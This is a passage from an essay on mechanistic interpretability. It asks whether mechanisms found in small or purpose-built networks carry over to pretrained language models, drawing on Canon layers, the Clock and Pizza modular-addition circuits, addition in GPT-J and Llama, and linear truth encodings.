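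However, they object only to analogues of things nobody can test. They accept that an analogue can confirm claims about its target when researchers can compare the two, as they can with any language model whose weights are public. The objection still applies to commercial models that outsiders can't inspect and to models nobody has trained yet. For those, an open language model is itself an analogue, though a much closer one than a toy network.

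### Sixty-four pretraining runs

An unusually expensive comparison between synthetic and ordinary training comes from Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies whose Part 4.2 tests findings from Part 4.1. In Part 4.1, he trained models of up to 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks, each of which taught one skill, such as storing facts or following a chain of references. These experiments led him to add "Canon layers" to the models. A Canon layer gives each position direct access to the three before it:

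$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the vector at position *t*, the *w*s are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The layers add less than 0.2% to a model's parameters.

They helped in the synthetic experiments. But when Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text, a typical scale for academic research, the gains were generally smaller than the variation between random seeds.

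For Part 4.2, he trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. Sixteen were transformers, with and without Canon layers. The other 48 were linear models from three families (GLA, GDN and Mamba2), which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. The table compares the synthetic findings with results from both scales of ordinary pretraining.

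| Finding in small synthetic models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes, in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, using less position encoding helps on texts longer than those in training | Yes | Yes, for the two changes together |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes, in almost every case |
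| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Within the noise | Yes |
| A compressed output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Yes, in runs he doesn't report |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving information from the prompt | Yes, but less convincingly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly than transformers | All models fail | No model reliably beats chance |

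In the larger runs, even the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them at every combination of size and training length. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving.

Six of the seven findings held up at the larger scale, which is a good record. The evidence for the output gate finding is weaker, because Part 4.1 did not include it and the larger runs that support it are unpublished.

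Allen-Zhu was testing his own earlier findings, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he took some precautions against bias. He tuned the learning rate for every model, including those he expected to do worse, and published the code and results for all 64 runs. His plain 8-billion-parameter transformer also scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, so the baseline that Canon layers beat wasn't weak. Other groups have since put similar layers into much larger models, but a controlled replication by one of them would be better evidence.

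These findings are also about which architectures work better and what skills they acquire, and they don't establish what computation produces a skill. The closest thing to a mechanistic claim is about the delta rule, the part of GDN that corrects what is already in its memory. GLA and GDN had almost the same training loss when both had Canon layers, so Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may mainly give the model access to neighbouring tokens. But models with similar losses can perform very differently. When he put 2,000 tokens of unrelated text around a few birth years, the 3-billion-parameter GLA recalled the right year 71.4% of the time and GDN 54.9%.

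### When every model scores at chance

Allen-Zhu at first judged his synthetic experiments against ordinary pretraining, but he came to argue that ordinary pretraining can be less informative than synthetic experiments for distinguishing between architectures. One reason is that Canon layers showed no clear benefit in his first web-text experiments, yet later gave consistent gains with more tokens and better data. The first experiments were too insensitive to detect the gain, so their result was not evidence that the layers don't work. He can't say whether the extra tokens or the better data made the difference.

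His other reason comes from a simple reasoning task. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then matches each of them with a new person born in the same year ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). The model must complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year without writing intermediate steps. This takes two hops, from Bob to Ann and from Ann to the year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

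Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it could answer a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Every model scored at least 99.1% on a one-hop version that stated the person's birth year directly, so the format did not cause the low scores.

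Scores this close to chance can't rank the architectures. Allen-Zhu asked 1,000 questions at each text length, so sampling error would typically create a gap of about two points between two models that were both guessing. A model that had learned to answer 3% of the questions would score only two points above one that had learned nothing. The scores at this stage would look much the same whether or not transformers learn two-hop reasoning faster than linear models, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

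Larger models may well learn the task, but each 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000, and a three-hop question would probably cause the same problem. Small synthetic models avoid this because researchers can give them enough examples to learn the skill. On one such task, a transformer with Canon layers quickly reached almost perfect accuracy, while linear models with Canon layers struggled to reach 99% even at one or two hops. The computing time used for the 64 large runs is enough for 10,000 to 100,000 small ones.

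This is a strong case for using built networks to compare how readily two architectures learn a skill from data that teach it, but a much weaker one for using them to tell whether ordinary pretraining teaches the skill at all. The models understood the format and could retrieve a year, but their chance scores show that most still couldn't take the second hop. A trillion tokens of web text did not produce reliable two-hop reasoning in models of this size, however well a synthetic network did.

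Allen-Zhu cautions that an architecture may be able to express a computation without being able to learn it ("existence is cheap; learnability is everything"). Similarly, a network may learn a skill from data designed to teach it but not from natural training data.

### Predictions of ease and difficulty

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) provides less encouraging evidence. It compares seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do. Most replace the transformer with a simpler object, such as a fixed-depth logic circuit, and classify a task as easy if that object can solve it for inputs of any length. The tasks include deciding whether at least half the bits in a string are 1 (majority), deciding whether the number of 1s is odd (parity), and adding binary numbers.

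Altabaa and colleagues worked out what each theory predicts for 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had gaps. They then trained small four-layer transformers on each task. They also gave 17 of the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a written description and three solved examples. The theories describe a single pass through the network, so the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They counted a task as easy if a model still scored at least 90% on the longest inputs, after correcting for guessing where appropriate. These totals combine the predictions of all seven theories.

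| | "Hard" predictions that were right | "Easy" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained on the task | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 |
| Pretrained language models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 |

For pretrained models, predictions that a task would be hard were right 95% of the time, and predictions that a task would be easy were right only 16% of the time. But the pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so about 35 of the 40 "hard" predictions would have been right even if they were unrelated to the outcomes. Calling every task hard would have been right on 15 tasks, three more than the most successful theory.

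Likelihood ratios correct for this. The theories predicted "hard" in 38 of the 96 cases where the pretrained models failed (40%) and in 2 of the 13 where they succeeded (15%), a ratio of about 2.6 in favour of failure. For "easy" predictions, the ratio in favour of success is only 1.4. Both ratios are rough because they depend on just two tasks that the models solved.

Predictions that a task will be easy for a network often rest on a hand-written solution, or only on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible. Neither implies that training will find a solution.

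A theory can also correctly predict that a task will be hard, but for the wrong reason. Several theories imply that transformers can't represent parity for inputs of every length. But the small transformers couldn't fit even their eight-bit training examples, and accuracy on a large training set stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was learning the task, and only one of the seven theories is about learning.

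Their results also allow a direct comparison between built and pretrained networks on 17 shared tasks. The small transformers learned six, and the pretrained models solved only one of those. The pretrained models also solved one of the eleven tasks that the small transformers failed. Because the pretrained models failed nearly every task, a small transformer's result on a task barely helped predict theirs.

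The comparison was uneven because the small transformers trained on up to 65,536 examples of a single task, while the pretrained models were given only three. When Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning back on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. Failing a task also doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant mechanism. One of the failed tasks was to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol after it. Induction heads do this, and pretrained models have them. But the longest inputs had 128 symbols drawn from an alphabet of four, so the last symbol would typically have occurred about thirty times before, and the model had to pick out the most recent one.

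Small networks were a much better guide in Allen-Zhu's study, probably because most of his predictions compared two architectures. He trained both on the same text, so if the text taught a skill badly, both did worse at it. A prediction that a particular task will be easy for pretrained models can fail simply because their training didn't teach the task.

### Conditions for transfer

A mechanism found in a built network is more likely to exist in ordinary models if ordinary training also rewards it. Researchers can often check this in the training text before they look inside any model. Copying clearly helps a model predict ordinary text, which often repeats itself. It is much less clear how often fitting a linear regression to the prompt would help a model predict the next word of a web page.

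How a result changes as the network becomes more like an ordinary one is also evidence of whether it will carry over. In the runs on a trillion tokens, Canon layers saved transformers between 25% and 32% of their training tokens at all three sizes, with no sign of a decline. For GLA, the saving fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. Only the transformer result gives much reason to expect a similar saving in a far larger model. In the regression experiments, the match with gradient descent got worse when von Oswald's team added standard parts of a language model, which is a reason to doubt that the match carries over.

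If these checks are encouraging, researchers still need to examine an unmodified model at the stage where it is most likely to differ, using a test that would detect the mechanism if it were there. Built networks can serve as positive controls for this test, because researchers know that they contain the mechanism. If the test misses the mechanism in a built network, a negative result on a language model is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. Even a test that works on a small built network may fail on a large model that is doing many other things at once.

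Impossibility claims need less of this evidence, because a proof that no transformer of a certain kind can do a task covers every network of that kind, however people trained it. The conclusion carries over to real models if they satisfy the proof's assumptions, but they often don't. For example, theories in which each attention head looks at only one position imply that transformers can't compute a majority for inputs of every length, yet small transformers learned to do it on inputs eight times longer than any in their training.

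For claims about mechanisms, researchers also have to decide in advance how closely a language model's computation must match the built network's. Otherwise they could count almost any partial resemblance as a success.

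## What counts as the same mechanism: addition in small networks and in language models

Circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) in two models can be alike in some respects and different in others. Trott proposes five axes for comparing them. He borrows the idea from neuroscience, where researchers can classify cells by what they do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though no two brains are identical.

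| Axis | Two circuits correspond if |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job, so removing either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way |
| Position | They are at a similar depth in their models |
| Development | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relation | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configuration | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

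Circuits can match in one respect, such as when they develop, and differ in another, such as their position. Trott compared nine versions of Pythia-14M, a small open language model, that started from different random seeds. The heads that attend to the previous token developed at about the same time in all nine, but they tended to be in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. A head's number within its layer doesn't matter for this comparison, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary.

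### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott chose previous-token heads because they are simple and probably useful to any language model, especially as the first step of an induction circuit. He looked for them in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. He ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every token after the first in a sentence, he measured the share of a head's attention that went to the previous token, then averaged these shares to score the head for that sentence. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

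In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to stand out at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The models' curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Position in the network was less consistent, especially between sizes, though later layers generally gave less attention to the previous token.

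The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that start low and then rise will be highly correlated. All 36 models also learned from the same data, which could account for some of the agreement on timing. More importantly, Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they do. He explains in a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, that identifying their function would take a causal intervention. The study therefore leaves open the question of function, the axis he considers most important.

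Trott answers several objections. One is that function alone is enough to show that two circuits are the same. He agrees that function is probably the only axis on which circuits must match, but thinks agreement on the others should make researchers more confident. Another is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model, so nobody will need to generalise. He replies that researchers would still need a way to tell which of those circuits are alike. A third is that previous-token heads are too easy a case. He replies that if findings don't generalise there, they are unlikely to do so anywhere. He also concedes that most models have no public seeds or checkpoints, and that the models people have built aren't a representative sample of possible ones.

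The functional axis doesn't settle whether two circuits use the same mechanism, because they can give the same output for every input and still calculate it differently. Mechanistic claims are usually about the calculation, and research on addition shows why this difference matters.

### Adding by rotating angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to add the rest correctly. Nanda's team built it to study how new abilities emerge during training. They didn't claim that language models add in the same way, and they noted that larger models solve much harder tasks with larger and more numerous circuits.

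The network represents each number by sines and cosines, as a position on a circle. It then adds the angles with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30°. Three hours after 10 o'clock, the time is 1 o'clock. The angle for 10 is 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the angle for 3 is 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give

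$$\cos w(10+3)=0.5\times0-(-0.866)\times1=0.866$$
$$\sin w(10+3)=(-0.866)\times0+0.5\times1=0.5$$

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle for 1. The sum wraps around without a separate step to subtract 12.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate *c* by cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. But with 113 numbers, a single wave gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five waves of different frequencies, each of which gives near-perfect scores to different wrong answers.

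The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A sum of five such waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency, and replacing their activations with fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Nanda and colleagues halved the loss by keeping only the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines, and removing those directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

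### Delayed generalisation

This network is also a standard example of grokking, where a network fits its training data early but works on new data only much later. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to track what happened in between. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the rotation mechanism over the next 8,000, while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive the change, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation. The network never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, it generalised without the delay.

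In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) derived that this delay should be inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay and, for large moduli, to the modulus. His experiments closely matched both predictions. Networks with a modulus of 17 or less hadn't generalised after 50,000 steps.

There is little reason to expect such laws for the delay to hold for language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. They conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over directly. The much weaker claim that a mechanism can form before behaviour improves has more support. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that attention patterns for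 syntax emerged in a masked language model before its grammar scores improved.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can add on a circle without using rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the procedure Nanda's team had described, which Zhong's team call the Clock. The other differed only in that its attention was fixed to weight every position equally. It also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different procedure, the Pizza.

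The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre of the circle, and the network finds the line closest to the average, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can compute easily. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible.

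The two procedures can give the same answers with different confidence. Both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 equal 1 on a 12-hour clock. The Clock gives the right answer the same score in both cases. In the Pizza, the score is proportional to the distance between the average and the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 6 and 7. Numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, average to the centre, which gives no information about their sum. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

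Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by keeping one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. If the team had tested only the Clock, they could easily have taken the 75% fit as confirmation. A theory can fit a network fairly well even when the network works another way, so a good fit is weak evidence until someone tests the alternatives.

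Many of the networks in Zhong's paper used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular representations, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" of modular addition and cites Zhong's paper as part of its evidence. Some of the disagreement may come from Zhong's strict cutoff, which excluded nearly circular networks, but other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The lower share of circles in deeper networks is a reason for caution about models with dozens of layers.

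Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons behind each representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention use the same algorithm, because their representations have equivalent shapes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it.

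These papers may well be right about what the networks share. But a description that covers both networks can't explain why one is much more confident about 6 + 7 than about 10 + 3, so predicting a network's errors requires the more detailed description.

### Addition in pretrained language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested the Clock on three models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively. A circle alone isn't enough for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. The researchers proposed that the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole structure a helix, because a line combined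 with a circle makes one.

The experiment tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 7.21. Using the right number's complete activation instead raised it by 8.34, an approximation from the nine directions with the most variance by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the curve isn't simply flexible enough to fit anything.

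They then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. The researchers also replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves and removed the influence of the rest. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

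In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They also traced the calculation to a small set of neurons in the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of each layer, but they describe it as a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and other neurons respond when the first number is even. Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule.

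Interventions supported this account. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on problems it normally solved, removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, which averaged 95% before the removal, fell by 29 points on problems the rule applied to and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, they removed 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem, and accuracy fell close to zero.

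*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, linked interpretable features into circuits. According to a review by the blogger ht0324, the paper describes Haiku as adding with learned heuristics and "lookup table" features rather than a standard algorithm. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. This determines only the last digit, so Haiku must get the rest in some other way.

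### Why the evidence hasn't settled the algorithm

Rotation and a lookup table can both describe the same component. On a circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. Both methods therefore give the same last digit for this sum. Haiku's feature is also periodic, since it responds to 16 and 26 as well as to 6. The descriptions differ on whether a single operation handles all hundred pairs of last digits or separate components handle different pairs.

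The main results on each side don't distinguish well between these possibilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for *a* + *b* compelling evidence of the Clock. But a model that represents all numbers as helices would probably represent the answer as a helix however it computed the sum. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two input helices, which is where the Clock would have to multiply sines and cosines.

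Nikankin's classification could make the opposite mistake, counting a periodic neuron as one that follows a heuristic rule. A neuron counts as following a rule if at least 60% of its strongest responses overlap with the problems the rule covers. A neuron whose response is a wave with period 10 in *a* + *b* could therefore be classified as following a rule about the last digit of the answer. Removing it would also do the most damage to sums near the peak of its wave, much as the heuristic account predicts. Nikankin's team accept that models use periodic features to add, but think these features explain only part of the mechanism.

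A model may also use both. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock could be one of several methods working together, and note that the helix for *a* + *b* has less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Their result is limited to models that treat each of these numbers as one token. Gemma-2-9B, for example, splits numbers into single digits, so it must also have some way to combine the digits.

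Periodic representation is the part of the small-network account that clearly also holds in language models, with causal evidence from three pretrained models. The match isn't exact, because the periods in the language models fit decimal notation, whereas the frequencies in Nanda's network have no connection with it and vary between training runs. Language models may also have developed periodic features for reasons other than addition, since the last digit of a number is useful for many purposes. They also need the linear part of the helix, which addition modulo 113 doesn't require.

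The mechanisms also develop differently during training. In Nanda's network, rotation replaced a memorised solution. Nikankin's team followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Its rules built up gradually and were already the main source of its accuracy at step 23,000.

Whether the mechanism transferred therefore depends on how finely someone describes it.

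| Description | Clock and Pizza networks | Small circular networks and the three pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Represents numbers as waves | Same | Same, but the pretrained models add a linear part |
| Turns waves for *a* and *b* into waves for *a* + *b* | Same | Probably the same |
| Does this by multiplying sines and cosines | Different | Unknown |
| Uses the same frequencies | Varies between training runs | Different |

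A researcher who picks a row after seeing the results can report either success or failure, and retreating to a coarser description makes a theory harder to refute.

### Shared algorithmic cores

Schiffman proposes comparing models by their cores rather than their individual neurons. A core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that is both sufficient for a task (the model still performs it with only those directions) and necessary (its performance falls to near chance without them). Under this standard, two models share a mechanism if their cores have the same structure, even if their weights differ.

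By this standard, three two-layer transformers that he trained to add modulo 53 all used rotation, though at different frequencies. With continued weight decay, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks spread the same calculation over more frequencies. This supports leaving frequencies out of the definition of the mechanism.

Schiffman also found shared cores in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each one, a single direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Flipping this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that models with different architectures and training data can converge on the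 same representation.

Schiffman didn't test addition in the pretrained models, and finding a core there might not resolve the dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark have shown that removing the helix's directions from a number's activation harms addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Schiffman identifies rotation by fitting a map from the activations for one number to those for the next. But if a model represents both its inputs and its answers as helices, the map from *a* to *a* + 3 will include rotations whenever the answers are right, even if the model looked them up in a table. Distinguishing rotation from lookup would require evidence about the neurons between the inputs and the answers.

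## Predictions that separate a theory from its rivals: how models encode truth

The helix for *a* + *b* was consistent with both rotation and lookup. Many successful tests on unmodified models have the same weakness, because they confirm predictions that rival theories also make. To separate a theory from its rivals, a test has to look for something that the theory's mechanism would produce and a different mechanism probably wouldn't.

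A theory can pass many tests on real models and gain little support when a rival predicts nearly the same results, as has happened with one theory of how language models represent truth. Suppose a pattern would appear with probability 0.95 if a theory is true and 0.9 if a rival is true. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and ten independent findings like it give a combined ratio of about 1.7. Finding a single pattern with probability 0.6 under the theory and 0.05 under the rival gives a ratio of 12.

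### Why a model might keep track of truth

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the same probe can work on subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate explanations of why training produces this pattern and how a network computes it.

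The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why language models encode truth. It holds that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, "flat" is more likely to follow "the Earth is". A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether the text is truthful.

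To study this, they generated sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are right. Otherwise, both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves this many bits on the last token:

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

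The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are true, as in most of the experiments. Networks trained on these sequences are purpose-built through their data, because the two halves of a sequence are always both true or both false and the network has little else to learn.

### How a true pair cancels

The explanation of how comes from a one-layer transformer whose attention is fixed to average all the tokens so far. A matrix *W* determines what each token contributes to that average. After training, it did roughly the following to a subject *x* and an attribute *y*:

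$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y$$

*e* is a token's input direction, and *u* is the output direction that makes a token more probable. *g*(*x*) is the right attribute for *x*, *g*⁻¹(*y*) is the subject that *y* belongs to, and the other coefficients are positive. "France" subtracts its own input direction and promotes "Paris". "Paris" adds the input direction of "France" and demotes itself. If all four coefficients are 1, these contributions cancel completely. "France" and "Rome" instead leave the input direction of "Italy" minus that of "France", plus the output direction of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

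The vector is therefore shorter after a true pair. The network then normalises the vector, dividing it by its length, which makes truth linearly readable. In the simplest case, the vector at the attribute also has one component of size 1 for the token itself and another for its position. Averaging over two tokens halves each leftover term, so the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. Normalisation changes the position component from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 (0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (0.58) for a false one, so a threshold on that component separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear classifier can separate true pairs from false ones at this token.

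Normalisation also adjusts the network's confidence. Dividing by a smaller length after a true pair spreads the output scores further apart, so the network puts most of its probability on the correct second attribute. After a false pair, it spreads probability more evenly across the possible attributes.

### Two phases, and a failed prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer network, including its attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the right second attribute even after a false pair. A probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. Around the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. The probe did no better than chance just before normalisation but worked just after it. This is good evidence that the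 network relies on something close to the mechanism in the simplified model.

The simplified model and the trained network give different results when every training statement is true. In the simplified model, truth still becomes linearly readable, because cancellation follows from how the network stores facts. The trained network developed no truth encoding in this case, although it developed one when 99.9% of sequences were true. Ravfogel's team suggest that when nothing in the data is false, training pushes attention towards the current token, and information about the first pair never reaches the position that predicts the last attribute. But they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the encoding still develops when a few sequences are false.

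The simplified theory thus made a wrong prediction even about a network that resembles it far more closely than any language model does. The disagreement also shows that the two explanations are separate claims, since cancellation can occur when there are no false statements to cluster, and a model could track truth because false statements cluster but compute it in some way other than cancellation.

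The two phases also appeared when the team trained transformers with two, five and nine layers, including feed-forward parts, on simple factual sentences from the CounterFact dataset. However, the team paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The result therefore holds with ordinary wording and a more standard architecture, but the experiment doesn't show that natural text contains this pairing.

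### Whether natural text has the assumed clustering

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis against real text, using 71,274 descriptions of events from 2,913 articles, with each event labelled as certainly having happened or certainly not. About 2.1% of the events had the negative label. If negative labels were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article both had one would be 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

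This clustering is real but weak. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02 between two events in the same article, compared with essentially 1 between the two halves of a synthetic sequence. A language model would gain much less from tracking a variable that predicts so little.

A more serious problem is that the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the statement is true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) produced the labels for *MAVEN-Fact* by asking annotators to judge each event from the text alone. The attack in "the army did not attack" therefore gets the negative label even if the sentence is true, and the attack in "the army attacked" gets the positive label even if the sentence is false. The figures show that events described as not having happened cluster, as they would in an article about a cancelled festival. False statements may well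 cluster too, but measuring that would require fact-checking the statements on many web pages and counting how often false ones share a page.

### Tests on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel's team also tested unmodified models. They gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks. When two false sentences came first instead of two true ones, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of 4.55. A linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The team then subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences.

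All three results agree with the theory, but its main rival predicts them too. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group sources with shared features into "personas", some more truthful than others. False sentences would then suggest an unreliable persona. More simply, the model may continue whatever pattern it finds in its prompt, including a pattern of wrong answers. The experiment does count against a version of the persona account in which writing style is the only cue, because the false sentences differ from the true ones only in the attribute.

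The team needed a different test to look for signs of cancellation, and ran it on Pythia-6.9B. They found no evidence that normalisation makes truth linearly readable in this model. Truth became readable gradually, over many layers.

| Prediction | Would rivals predict it? | Result in a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| False context makes the right answer less probable | Yes | Yes, in Llama-3-8B |
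| A linear classifier separates true from false | Yes, this is what they set out to explain | Yes, in Llama-3-8B |
| Steering towards "true" makes the right answer more probable | Yes | Yes, in Llama-3-8B |
| The model memorises facts well before it encodes truth | Not necessarily | Only a faint echo, in Pythia-6.9B |
| Normalisation makes truth linearly readable | No | No evidence of it, in Pythia-6.9B |

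The evidence for two phases in Pythia comes from checkpoints saved during training. Each checkpoint was tested on how often the model's top choice was the right word, and on how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. By step 20,000 of 143,000, the model was right 66% of the time and the probe's AUC was 0.75. The final values were 88% and 0.83, so both had made about three quarters of their total improvement, measured from zero for the model and from 0.5 for the probe. In the synthetic network, by contrast, memorisation had finished long before the probe worked at all.

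Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a language model's training. That is plausible, but if the theory allows this much overlap, it no longer makes a distinctive prediction about timing. The researchers present their network as a proof of concept and write that "it is not likely that the same mechanism applies to real LMs".

### What a truth probe detects

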